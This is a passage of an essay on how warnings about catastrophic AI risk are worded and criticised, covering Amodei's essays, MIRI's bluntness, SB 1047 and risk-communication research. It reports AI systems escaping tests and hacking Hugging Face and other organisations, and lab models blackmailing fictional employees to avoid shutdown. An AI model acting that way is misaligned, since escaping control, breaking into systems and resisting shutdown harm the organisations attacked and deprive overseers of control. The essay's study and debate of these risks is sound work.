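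Amodei could have dropped most of the science fiction without losing any content, but in one place it is part of his argument. He points out that AI models train on many stories in which machines rebel, and he worries that the models might learn how to behave from those stories. A speaker cannot explain that danger without mentioning science fiction.

Greenblatt's complaint that the severity was unclear is also understandable. Amodei described five kinds of risk, from AI that acts against people's wishes to the indirect effects of rapid change. He wrote that AI could help a terrorist kill millions and that an AI system might decide to exterminate humanity. But he also wrote that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and that with decisive and careful action "our odds are good". That phrase is vague about likelihood rather than severity, since good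 odds could mean 70 percent or 99 percent, but a reader who assumes 99 percent may not think much about the catastrophe.

The two complaints are compatible, because an essay can contain lurid images and still leave readers unsure what the writer expects. To those critics, Amodei's vivid language made the essay seem sensational without making clear what he expected.

Other readers took Amodei's essay as a serious warning of something terrible and did not call it sensational. Ojha, in the personal blog post *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, wrote that Amodei described what was coming "clearly, carefully, and without theatrics". Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, called the essay thorough and turned to its policy recommendations. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended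 it more for its remedies than its warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei was warning of an imminent "real danger" of "civilization-level damage" unless people acted quickly and well. These four responses show that readers can react this way, but they are too few to show that most did.

Amodei's history of the backlash is less convincing than his advice. He blamed the backlash on how people spoke, but later in the essay he wrote that there is so much money in AI that "even the simplest measures" have trouble getting through. He also reported that American policymakers had largely rejected Anthropic's own proposals, which the company had always tried to make in a measured way. The exceptions included laws in California and New York, both supported by Anthropic, that require AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. If measured advocates with modest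 proposals mostly failed too, it is not clear that calmer campaigners would have done much better in 2023.

### Which charges better wording could avoid

Critics made six charges against these warnings: that they were false, rested on weak evidence, had an off-putting tone, came from self-interested speakers, distracted from present harms, or were the latest in a series of false alarms. Critics often made several of these charges in one article, but each calls for a different reply, and a writer can avoid only some of them by choosing better words.

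Criticism of tone is the easiest to avoid. Amodei, for example, could have begun with a laboratory experiment instead of a film. But a change of tone may also change what people understand, because they judge how bad something is partly by how the speaker sounds, as Besser's calm manner during the swine flu outbreak suggested.

Schneier objects to the content of the extinction claim, so no wording could satisfy both him and someone who thinks extinction is likely, unless each could interpret it differently. Both could accept the 2023 statement for two days, until Schneier saw the headlines.

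A speaker can partly answer the charge of weak evidence by claiming less. Amodei did so in January when he called the danger "a real risk with a measurable probability" and declined to call it probable. But this helps only if the speaker believes the weaker claim. Otherwise the speaker needs better evidence, and adding "could" and "may" to every sentence will only make the warning harder to understand.

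The distraction charge often depends on how far off the danger is. Schneier quoted the researchers Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought that most signatories of the 2023 statement believed runaway AI was still some way off and would need a scientific breakthrough. If so, they argued, people should give more weight to AI's present harms, such as its contribution to inequality. This was a reasonable argument about priorities, although they were guessing what the signatories believed. It became harder to make by July 2026, when the employees wrote that the leading companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research", though a critic could still reply that the companies were wrong. A speaker can weaken the charge by also discussing present harms. Experiments have found no consistent evidence that warnings of extinction make readers care less about those harms.

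### Commercial self-interest

Many of the sharpest critics in 2026 wrote more about Amodei's motives than about his claims. Quartz read his January essay as "a positioning statement" by a billionaire asking society to restrain a technology that his own company was helping to build. In September Trent wrote that Anthropic already had a marketing department, called "existential risk". He complained that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Amodei had chosen fairly restrained language by then, but it did not help, because critics who distrust a speaker can treat restraint as part of the sales pitch.

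Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) describes three versions of the claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe for their own benefit. In one, the warnings are advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everybody must be clever enough for office work. In another, they are meant to draw attention away from present harms. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which a company helps to shape rules that keep out its competitors.

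Alexander calls all three stories clearly false, partly because experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He also says that the people who run AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that such plots would be incredibly dumb.

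The survey and the earlier warnings are good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence about any particular proposal. Someone can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still favour the version of safety that suits their business, perhaps without noticing. Karpf makes this version of the charge. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He concludes that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

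Details of the policies are more informative than speculation about motives. The two state laws that Anthropic supported do not apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million, as Amodei notes, so they were a poor way to keep out small competitors. His support for limits on selling chips to China is easier to reconcile with self-interest, since it holds back foreign rivals. So is his proposal that the leading companies agree on the pace of progress. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, backed parts of the plan but insisted that "a handful of entities" must not control the future of AI, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

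A company could also show that it means what it says by accepting burdens before its rivals do. In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. This is a real burden, though a much smaller one than slowing down while its rivals did not. The share of employees who signed the July letter differed between companies. Anthropic's staff may have signed more readily because a slower race would protect the company's lead, or because people who worry about AI choose to work there.

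Even if the motive were proven, we would know little more about whether the warning was true. Fire alarm manufacturers profit from fear of fire, but the danger is real. The motive matters more when hearers can rely only on the speaker's word, as is often the case when a company describes its own unreleased models. Speakers without an AI company mostly avoid the charge of self-interest, but not entirely. The Atlantic titled Adam Becker's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", which implies that people can serve the industry's interests without being paid.

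### What the warnings actually predicted

Some critics say that people have been announcing disaster from AI for years and that it never comes. They have real examples, such as OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it for things like fake news. OpenAI released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But the danger it had described was far smaller than extinction, so the episode is more a reason to doubt the company's judgement than an example of a failed prediction of catastrophe.

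None of the five warnings in the table had been proved wrong by December 2026. The 2023 statement gives no date for a catastrophe and does not forecast one. The book's claim applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence, which nobody had done. The employees wrote of "a real risk", which can exist without anything going wrong.

Amodei came closer to giving dates in January 2026, when he wrote that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one to two years away, but could also be much further off. In a footnote, he said he expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Critics can start checking the jobs forecast in 2027 and finish in 2031, if they agree on what counts as disruption.

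Amodei's September 2026 essay describes the most specific danger. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That deadline falls between March and September 2027. If nothing has happened by then, critics will probably call the warning a false alarm, but he was describing what such a swarm could do if its developers had not made it safe. Judging the forecast would require testing whether agents had that ability, and he could have made this easier by naming a test in advance.

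According to Trent, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. If the chance is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that humanity will be alive in 2036 and that people will say his warning was wrong.

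The charge of having raised false alarms is mostly unfair to these five documents, although it is fair to anyone who confidently forecast a disaster that did not come. The documents avoid it largely because they say so little about when anything will happen, which leaves them open to the complaint that nobody can test their claims. A speaker can avoid both criticisms only by making some dated predictions that turn out to be right.

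In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the 2023 proposal to pause AI development had "made little sense". He argued that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He was objecting to the remedy and its timing, not to the claim of danger. Supporters of the pause could answer that governments might have used the time to write rules, even if researchers had learned little.

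### After the break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages took part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

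These incidents gave speakers new examples to cite. In January Amodei had relied mainly on laboratory behaviour, such as models that blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down, and had to answer the objection that researchers had entrapped the models with artificial situations. In September he could cite an attack on a real company. He conceded that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe.

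Several critics who wrote that month no longer disputed that there was something to worry about. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but described the previous ten days of conversation as "absurd and irresponsible". He had earlier dismissed one popular retelling of the Hugging Face attack as "sci-fi". He was accusing the people talking of sensationalism, not rejecting the view that AI is dangerous. Karpf argued about who should be in charge. In focus groups that Engagious ran that summer, the Hugging Face attack seems to have made listeners less inclined to dismiss future dangers as fearmongering.

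The break-ins may explain only part of the change in how critics responded. Amodei's January essay described extermination, while his September essay described damage to the internet, so critics had less reason to call the later one extreme. His company was also closer to selling shares by September, which made its motives an obvious subject. Either difference could have moved the argument away from whether the danger was real. A handful of articles is also too small a sample to show how the public had changed.

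The incidents also fit more than one view of AI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that the hacks might show either an uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". In 2023 Schneier had approvingly quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected annoying and grumpy machines to appear long before dangerous ones. Someone who agrees with Brooks could say that the annoying machines had now appeared and given people the advance notice he had promised, while someone who expects catastrophe could say that this notice left little time.

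More people in the industry supported slowing down. Altman told an interviewer in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Gold. In September he, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace, The Indian Express reported. The change was in what they were willing to do about a danger they had already acknowledged in 2023, when Altman and Hassabis supported the extinction statement and Musk signed the call for a pause.

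Amodei's own change of mind is better documented. In January he called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, though he thought a slight moderation was possible. He also wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". By September he thought he had that evidence, because AI was now speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had happened. His change of mind is more credible because he had said beforehand what kind of evidence would cause it. But since he gave two reasons, nobody can tell how much the attack contributed by itself.

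Critics made the charge of self-interest after the incidents much as they had before. David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Eleven months later he was among the first to question Amodei's motives for wanting a slowdown. An attack by a rival's models gave Sacks a reason to reconsider whether the fear was groundless, but it had little bearing on why Anthropic wanted regulation, so he had no particular reason to reconsider the charge of self-interest.

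Governments mostly argued about which country would lead in AI rather than about the danger. According to Alberto, Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone could accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still hold that view if they thought losing the race to China would be worse. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, extended the charge of self-interest from a company to a country, accusing Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

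By the end of September, the White House had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and had signed a voluntary accord with American technology companies. In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the channel and said the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. Officials had therefore turned down the most demanding request but accepted some milder ones within weeks, which would be surprising if they had considered the whole warning hype. They may also have been responding to the break-ins, voters or the companies' lobbying.

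Congress's response is harder to judge. Trent wrote that lawmakers "reached for the nearest microphone" after the September essay, but making a quick statement doesn't commit a lawmaker to anything. In November Amodei was still offering only "an early outline" of possible legislation, which included independent testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He continued to reject a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

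One later critic thought the warnings were too mild. On 2 December, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei always felt obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that he asserted without argument that everything would turn out well if people did their jobs. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He had sounded more alarmed ten months earlier, before any of the break-ins had come to light.

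## What follows for speaking about AI risk

People who fear that AI will kill everyone disagree about how plainly to say so. Some think years of careful wording have left politicians unaware of the danger, while others think blunt wording would drive away the allies they need. Both sides argue mostly from private meetings and single campaigns, which rarely show what would have happened with different wording.

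### The case for blunt statement

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that many people who understand the danger are too timid, especially in Washington. By courage he means naming the problem that actually worries the speaker, which he says anyone can do politely. His test is whether the speaker has conveyed the situation's "direness as you perceive it", which he distinguishes from causing as much concern as possible. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but tells a senator only that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons, fails this test. By the same test, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should sound less alarmed than someone who puts it at 95 percent, and neither has to repeat the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

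Soares recalls a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, mainly that AI would start improving itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could begin in as little as three years.

A commenter objected that such stories show which beliefs politicians welcome, not how to voice them. That seems right, because the official already held the belief and nobody at the table had stated it to him bluntly. But the guests had misjudged him, and part of Soares's argument is that people often choose a milder topic because they wrongly expect it to be better received.

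His other evidence is the early response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one claimed to have no time. They also emailed famous people without an introduction, but few replied. Most elected officials declined to comment, including some who praised the book in private.

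Endorsements are a poor measure of how an audience takes a warning, because the two men chose whom to ask and anyone who found the book overblown could say they were too busy. Still, five out of seven would be surprising if national security experts generally regarded talk of extinction as hysterical. In the qualified statement, which the If Anyone Builds It website reproduces, John Shanahan questioned the forecast without accusing anyone of sensationalism. Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction but said this might reflect "a failure of imagination on my part". He called the book's proposals important.

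Yudkowsky and Soares also argue on the website that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would mostly do nothing to prevent superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence. Both arguments apply only to speakers who share their main fear, so a biologist who worries most about bioterrorism is not being timid when she talks about it.

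The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where both men work, had already made bluntness its policy. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) set out to persuade major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Advisers had urged MIRI to stay within the Overton window, the range of proposals that people currently consider acceptable. MIRI answered that other organisations were already doing so, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only "the full unvarnished message" could motivate such a drastic measure. It accepted that people might discount it or stop inviting it for a while.

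Other groups are already diplomatic, which is a reason for some organisations to be blunt, but not all of them. One or two candid groups might be enough while the rest go on negotiating. However, MIRI also says many people at the diplomatic organisations agree with it in private. If so, politicians who consult those people underestimate how many specialists are badly frightened.

MIRI's candour at least made the disagreement clear, whereas milder wording would have hidden it without resolving it. The first commenter on the strategy praised its honesty but rejected its content. This commenter put the chance of extinction below 20 percent, believed that several people at MIRI put it above 80 percent, and thought it premature to shut down a whole field on the basis of informal arguments.

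### The case for restraint

A speaker can show restraint by using a calmer tone, claiming less or asking for less. On tone, one commenter under Soares's post agreed that speakers should not sound ashamed, but warned them against treating a claim as obvious when the audience finds it strange. Listeners may suspect that the speaker thinks they are idiots or does not know how many people disagree. The commenter recommended stating concerns plainly while signalling which parts are easier to accept. For instance, people are readier to believe that AI will matter enormously than that an AI system might want to take what belongs to them. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe.

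Claiming less is honest only if the speaker believes the weaker claim. Another commenter did not believe the book's title and preferred to say that there is a real threat of extinction and that society should do more about it. Many people could honestly say the same.

Modest wording can also do harm when it makes the risk sound remote. People often hear that they should worry about something very unlikely because it would be terrible. Commenters pointed out that people learn to ignore such appeals, which resemble those of cranks and swindlers. A speaker who puts the risk at 10 percent therefore gains nothing by making it sound like one in a million.

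Someone who is very worried about AI can still reasonably ask for less than an end to its development. One commenter, writing as someone who puts the risk at 25 percent, declined to say simply that AI development should stop, because a movement to stop it might make many possible futures much worse. The commenter compared such a demand to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime had to end. They had a point about the regime, but much depended on what replaced it.

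Someone replied that people with this view often end up telling outsiders that stopping AI is naive, without adding that they would gladly stop if it could be done well. The first commenter admitted to sometimes doing this. A speaker can be blunt about the danger and cautious about the remedy, but listeners need to hear both.

How much bluntness weakens a warning may also change over time. A commenter who helped write a report in 2023 remembered strong resistance to words like "extinction" and even "AGI", but thought that by 2025 honesty no longer made such reports less effective. If so, some of the advice to show restraint in 2023 and some of the advice to show courage in 2025 could have been right. Restraint can also become a habit, as it seems to have among some climate scientists.

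### The lessons of SB 1047

The two sides drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to take steps to reduce the risk of disaster. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose regulations "with teeth". By his account, the final bill more or less required annual safety reports.

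A friend of Soares who helped write the California bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors. He thought its modest demands made the warning look suspicious, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. As evidence, he quoted complaints by J.D. Vance and Ted Cruz that regulation would protect established companies or help China. But neither man had a vote on the bill, and both might have opposed a stronger one just as firmly.

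A commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been tougher. AI companies and investors had lobbied against it, and a tougher bill would have given them more to attack. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, openly designed to prevent extinction, rather than the same one with a few more restrictions. He recalled thinking that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he acknowledged that this memory might be hindsight.

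If a modest bill has a 50 percent chance of becoming law and a tough one has a 20 percent chance, the tough bill is the better choice only if it would do more than two and a half times as much good. People who think annual reports would do almost nothing to prevent extinction will find that easy to believe, but people who see a modest law as the foundation for later ones will not. The two groups could therefore agree about how legislators react to the word "extinction" and still disagree about which bill to propose.

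### Advice from people who have publicised other dangers

In *Risk=Hazard+Outrage*, a class for public health students, Sandman (2024) distinguishes how dangerous a risk is, which he calls hazard, from how much it upsets people, which he calls outrage. He puts the correlation between the two at about 0.2, so hazard accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in outrage. He puts the correlation between outrage and how dangerous people believe a risk to be much higher, at about 0.7. He thinks the outrage mostly causes the belief, although the correlation alone cannot establish that.

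If Sandman is right, a speaker who gives an apathetic audience only facts will achieve little. He advises upsetting people who are in more danger than they realise and calming people who are in less, so that their outrage matches the hazard. He acknowledges that opinions about the hazard differ, and that a company and its critics may both follow this advice sincerely. Likewise, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent and someone who puts it at one in a million could both follow his advice and give opposite speeches.

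Sandman's advice on worst cases is easier to apply. In *Talking about a flu pandemic worst-case scenario*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, he tells speakers not to imply that the worst case is likely and not to understate how awful it could be. He thinks President George W. Bush made the first mistake before invading Iraq, by claiming to be nearly certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Sandman thinks Bush should have admitted that he could not confirm this and argued that even a small chance was unacceptable.

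Stressing that the worst case is unlikely may not calm people either. In *Talking about Worst Case Scenarios*, Sandman (1999) predicted that when a company stresses the low probability of an accident, its neighbours will stress how bad the accident would be. Sandman (2004) compared these two points to the ends of a seesaw. In a second list with the same title, Sandman (1999) judged a one-in-a-million risk of a million deaths to be worse than a single death by accident, although the expected number of deaths is the same. He also suggested discussing such scenarios at several levels of probability. Someone speaking about AI could say that she thinks a very costly cyberattack is likely and extinction much less so.

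For *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (2019), Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues interviewed 20 people about how experts had publicised bioterrorism, climate change and nuclear winter (the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war). Those who had warned of bioterrorism said that describing the danger without recommending any action could lead to accusations of fearmongering. One said he described what would happen if nobody acted and then listed simple things to do, a method he called "hurt 'em and heal 'em". This fits the experiments in which fear appeals worked better when they assured people that they could do something.

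But these advocates were judging their own success, and events seem to have helped them more than their technique did. One had struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff until the attacks of 11 September 2001. Members of Congress began contacting him the next day. Another thought the anthrax letters sent that autumn had raised awareness more than anything he had said.

The nuclear winter campaign shows how an extreme scenario can expose a warning to criticism. Carl Sagan, an astronomer with a popular television series, announced the theory in the magazine *Parade* in October 1983, before his team's paper appeared in a scientific journal. That paper assumed a war fought with 5,000 megatons of explosives. A companion paper by Ehrlich and other biologists assumed 10,000, because they "wished to impress decision-makers". Fellow scientists called this manipulative, and two of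 them argued that the likelier result was a milder "nuclear autumn". Yet Mikhail Gorbachev later told Ronald Reagan that nuclear winter had influenced his decisions on nuclear weapons, so the campaign may have worked despite the criticism.

Schoch-Spana and colleagues concluded that speakers should rely on middle-of-the-road scenarios rather than extreme ones. Sandman had told companies nearly the opposite. He advised them to discuss the true worst case instead of a milder "worst plausible case", because neighbours would be angrier if they discovered that a company had ignored a danger than if they thought it worried too much. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the speaker says which scenario is the worst case. Ehrlich and his colleagues made an extreme war their main example, which could easily give readers the wrong idea of what to expect. But a speaker whose main fear is extinction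 cannot describe a milder disaster instead without changing the subject.

The Johns Hopkins researchers also interviewed 44 experts about catastrophic biological risks. Many wanted speakers to present the danger as solvable, but one objected that if people come to see a catastrophic risk as routine, nobody will fund work on it or take it seriously.

### Whether warnings encourage violence

Another argument for restraint is that apocalyptic warnings might encourage violence. An unstable listener who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone might decide that attacking their staff is self-defence. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group. The group said it was committed to non-violence and had itself alerted the police.

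The discussion under Soares's post shows how easily an argument about a technology becomes one about people. One commenter wanted campaigners to stigmatise people in the AI industry and call them evil. Another compared the attitudes of many people in the industry to those of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. An OpenAI employee who works on AI safety objected to the Nazi comparisons and argued that radicals often harm their own causes. Others wanted to condemn the work without calling the workers evil. None of these commenters called for violence, but such language might encourage someone who already felt violent.

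In survey experiments, Nathan Kalmoe (2014) found that mildly violent metaphors in political messages, such as "fighting" for a cause, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, though not among people in general. Supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it, but if a warning reached 100 million people and moved one in ten million of them to violence, there would be ten attackers.

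The usual reply is that silence does harm too. If the danger is real, people who never hear about it cannot demand laws against it, and people who are already frightened may find only extremists willing to discuss it. Most people who hold an alarming belief also do nothing violent about it. Millions of Americans regard abortion as murder, but extremists in the United States have killed at least 11 people in attacks on abortion clinics and doctors since 1993. Nobody knows how many of those killings milder language would have prevented.

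A 10 percent chance that most people will die amounts to an expected toll of over 400 million, so the risk that a warning will provoke a few attacks may seem too small to justify silence. A speaker who relies on this calculation should also explain why it does not justify violence, because a would-be attacker can make the same calculation. Killing engineers is wrong, and it would almost certainly not stop a worldwide industry. It would also make governments less willing to listen to peaceful campaigners.

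Speakers should also be clear about who they think may use force. In a 2023 essay for *TIME*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant that states should enforce an international agreement, and he has rejected violence by individuals, but some critics took the essay as a call to violence.

These are good reasons to avoid calling particular people murderers and to tell frightened listeners what they can lawfully do. They are weaker reasons to understate the danger, because a listener could conclude that the risk of extinction justifies violence however calmly the speaker described it.

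### Policymakers and the public

Legislators have little time, but they can ask questions in private and have staff who can read more. The people who had warned of bioterrorism told Schoch-Spana and colleagues that they gave politicians a short list of points, because politicians mainly wanted to know how an attack would affect their own districts. One brought a bottle of harmless white powder to his talks to show how easily someone could carry anthrax through security. Speakers who fear superintelligence have no comparable demonstration. MIRI thinks the abilities that worry it most "can't really be shown in a demo" until it is too late, although speakers can now at least cite the break-ins of July 2026.

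A single conversation about AI risk can influence a legislator. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes a woman who was asked to explain AI risk to a California state senator and worked out what to say on the drive to his office. A few months later, she learned that he had taken her words to heart and was thinking about how he could help, which became part of the story behind SB 1047. Conversations that led to nothing rarely get told, so this example doesn't show how often such conversations succeed.

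Politicians risk more by supporting a warning publicly than by agreeing with it privately. When Soares wrote his post in 2025, none of the members of Congress who had privately praised his book would endorse the book publicly. People have suggested to him that officials who sound worried in private are just saying what they know their supporters want to hear. A speaker can learn more by asking an official for something specific and seeing whether they do it.

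Someone who warns of catastrophe can make a request that is less drastic than the warning. Besides calling for a shutdown, MIRI asks governments to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls they would need to halt dangerous AI development later. An official who doubts the off-switch will ever be needed could still support preparing it.

Officials may also have objections that a better description of the danger would not answer. When asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. He did not call the danger exaggerated. To persuade him, a speaker would need a proposal that also covered China.

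Members of the public usually spend less time on a warning than officials do, and they can do less about it. Sandman recommends short, interesting messages, repeated often, but he also thinks people tire of warnings, so speakers should save them for when people are listening. He advises offering frightened people a choice of things to do, because "action binds anxiety". A commenter on Soares's post, who called himself an outsider to the field, said ordinary people will read a light post about AI risk but soon lose heart because they feel they can't influence anything.

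The suggested actions should also have some chance of helping. Schoch-Spana and colleagues mention that recycling made climate change seem easier to handle, but recycling does little to limit warming. Writing to a representative about a particular bill is also a small step, but it is aimed at the people who can change the law.

A speaker can vary the length of the warning and the request to suit the audience, but should give every audience the same account of the danger, because each will probably hear eventually what the others were told. Sandman spent decades urging public health agencies to be more honest. They answered that their half-truths saved lives and had never backfired. He thinks they were right until COVID-19, when many Americans, most of them conservatives, stopped trusting the agencies.

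### One warning written four ways

Suppose a speaker believes there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill most people within 20 years, and wants to tell a legislator. The wordings below are illustrations, and nobody has tested them on an audience. The first is a euphemism:

> "Advanced AI presents significant challenges for society, and we must develop it responsibly."

This conveys almost nothing about severity, since a legislator could take it to refer to job losses or cheating in schools. Hardly anyone would call it sensational, but people could fairly call it vague, and evasive if they later learned what the speaker believed. Even people who have described the danger in detail sometimes talk this way. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI kills nearly everybody, but a commenter under Soares's post complained that its writers say in discussions that AI "could move against humans".

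The second version gives the worst case alone:

> "Picture billions of people dead within weeks, including almost everyone you love. AI could do that."

The severity is now clear, and the speaker believes every word. But the legislator learns nothing about how likely the catastrophe is and may think the speaker expects it. The charge of sensationalism is therefore partly deserved, more for what the speaker left out than for the corpses. The charge of fearmongering is also fair, since the speaker gives no evidence and suggests no action. Saying "will" instead of "could" would have plainly exaggerated a 10 percent risk.

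The third version gives the probability alone:

> "I put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI within 20 years at 10 percent."

This sounds sober, but "catastrophic" might mean a stock market crash, so the legislator learns how likely the event is but not what it is. A critic could fairly ask where the number came from, but would find it harder to justify a charge of sensationalism. Still, a legislator who took "catastrophic" to mean a crash might think the speaker was exaggerating a modest risk.

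The fourth version gives the severity and the probability, with grounds, uncertainty and a request:

> "I think there is about a one in ten chance that AI will kill most people alive within the next 20 years. That would be over four billion deaths, about 50 times as many as in the Second World War. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and nobody has shown how to keep such a system under control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked another company. Nobody was hurt, and this does not prove that later systems will kill anyone. My estimate is a judgement, and some experts would put the chance below 1 percent. I am asking you to support a law that requires independent tests of the most powerful models and lets the government halt work on any that fail."

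This takes about a minute to say. The legislator learns how bad the outcome would be and how likely the speaker thinks it is. The comparison with the war may help because people find it hard to grasp large numbers of deaths. Admitting uncertainty may reduce trust in the speaker, but experiments suggest the loss is usually small when the speaker gives a range.

Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 will still say the speaker exaggerates. The speaker deserves that charge if the evidence cannot support a figure anywhere near 10 percent, and rewording the warning would not fix that. A critic could fairly call the number subjective, but the speaker has already admitted this. A critic could also fairly say that one incident and a general worry about control are weak grounds for such a claim, so the speaker should be ready to give the longer argument.

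For a television audience, the speaker might have time only for this:

> "I think there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill most of us within 20 years. Some experts think that is far too high. But nobody has shown how to control AI that is smarter than people, so please ask your representative to make independent safety tests compulsory."

The short version of a warning gives the severity, the probability and the request but leaves out most of the grounds, so listeners have more reason to call it sensational. The speaker can reduce this problem by telling them where to find the rest.

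Soares would probably object to the request in both versions. He might ask why a speaker who thinks that most people may die would propose only tests. That is a fair question, and the speaker needs an honest answer. The speaker could say that good tests would show whether a halt was necessary. If the reason is instead that this legislature would accept nothing stronger than tests, the speaker should admit to wanting more.
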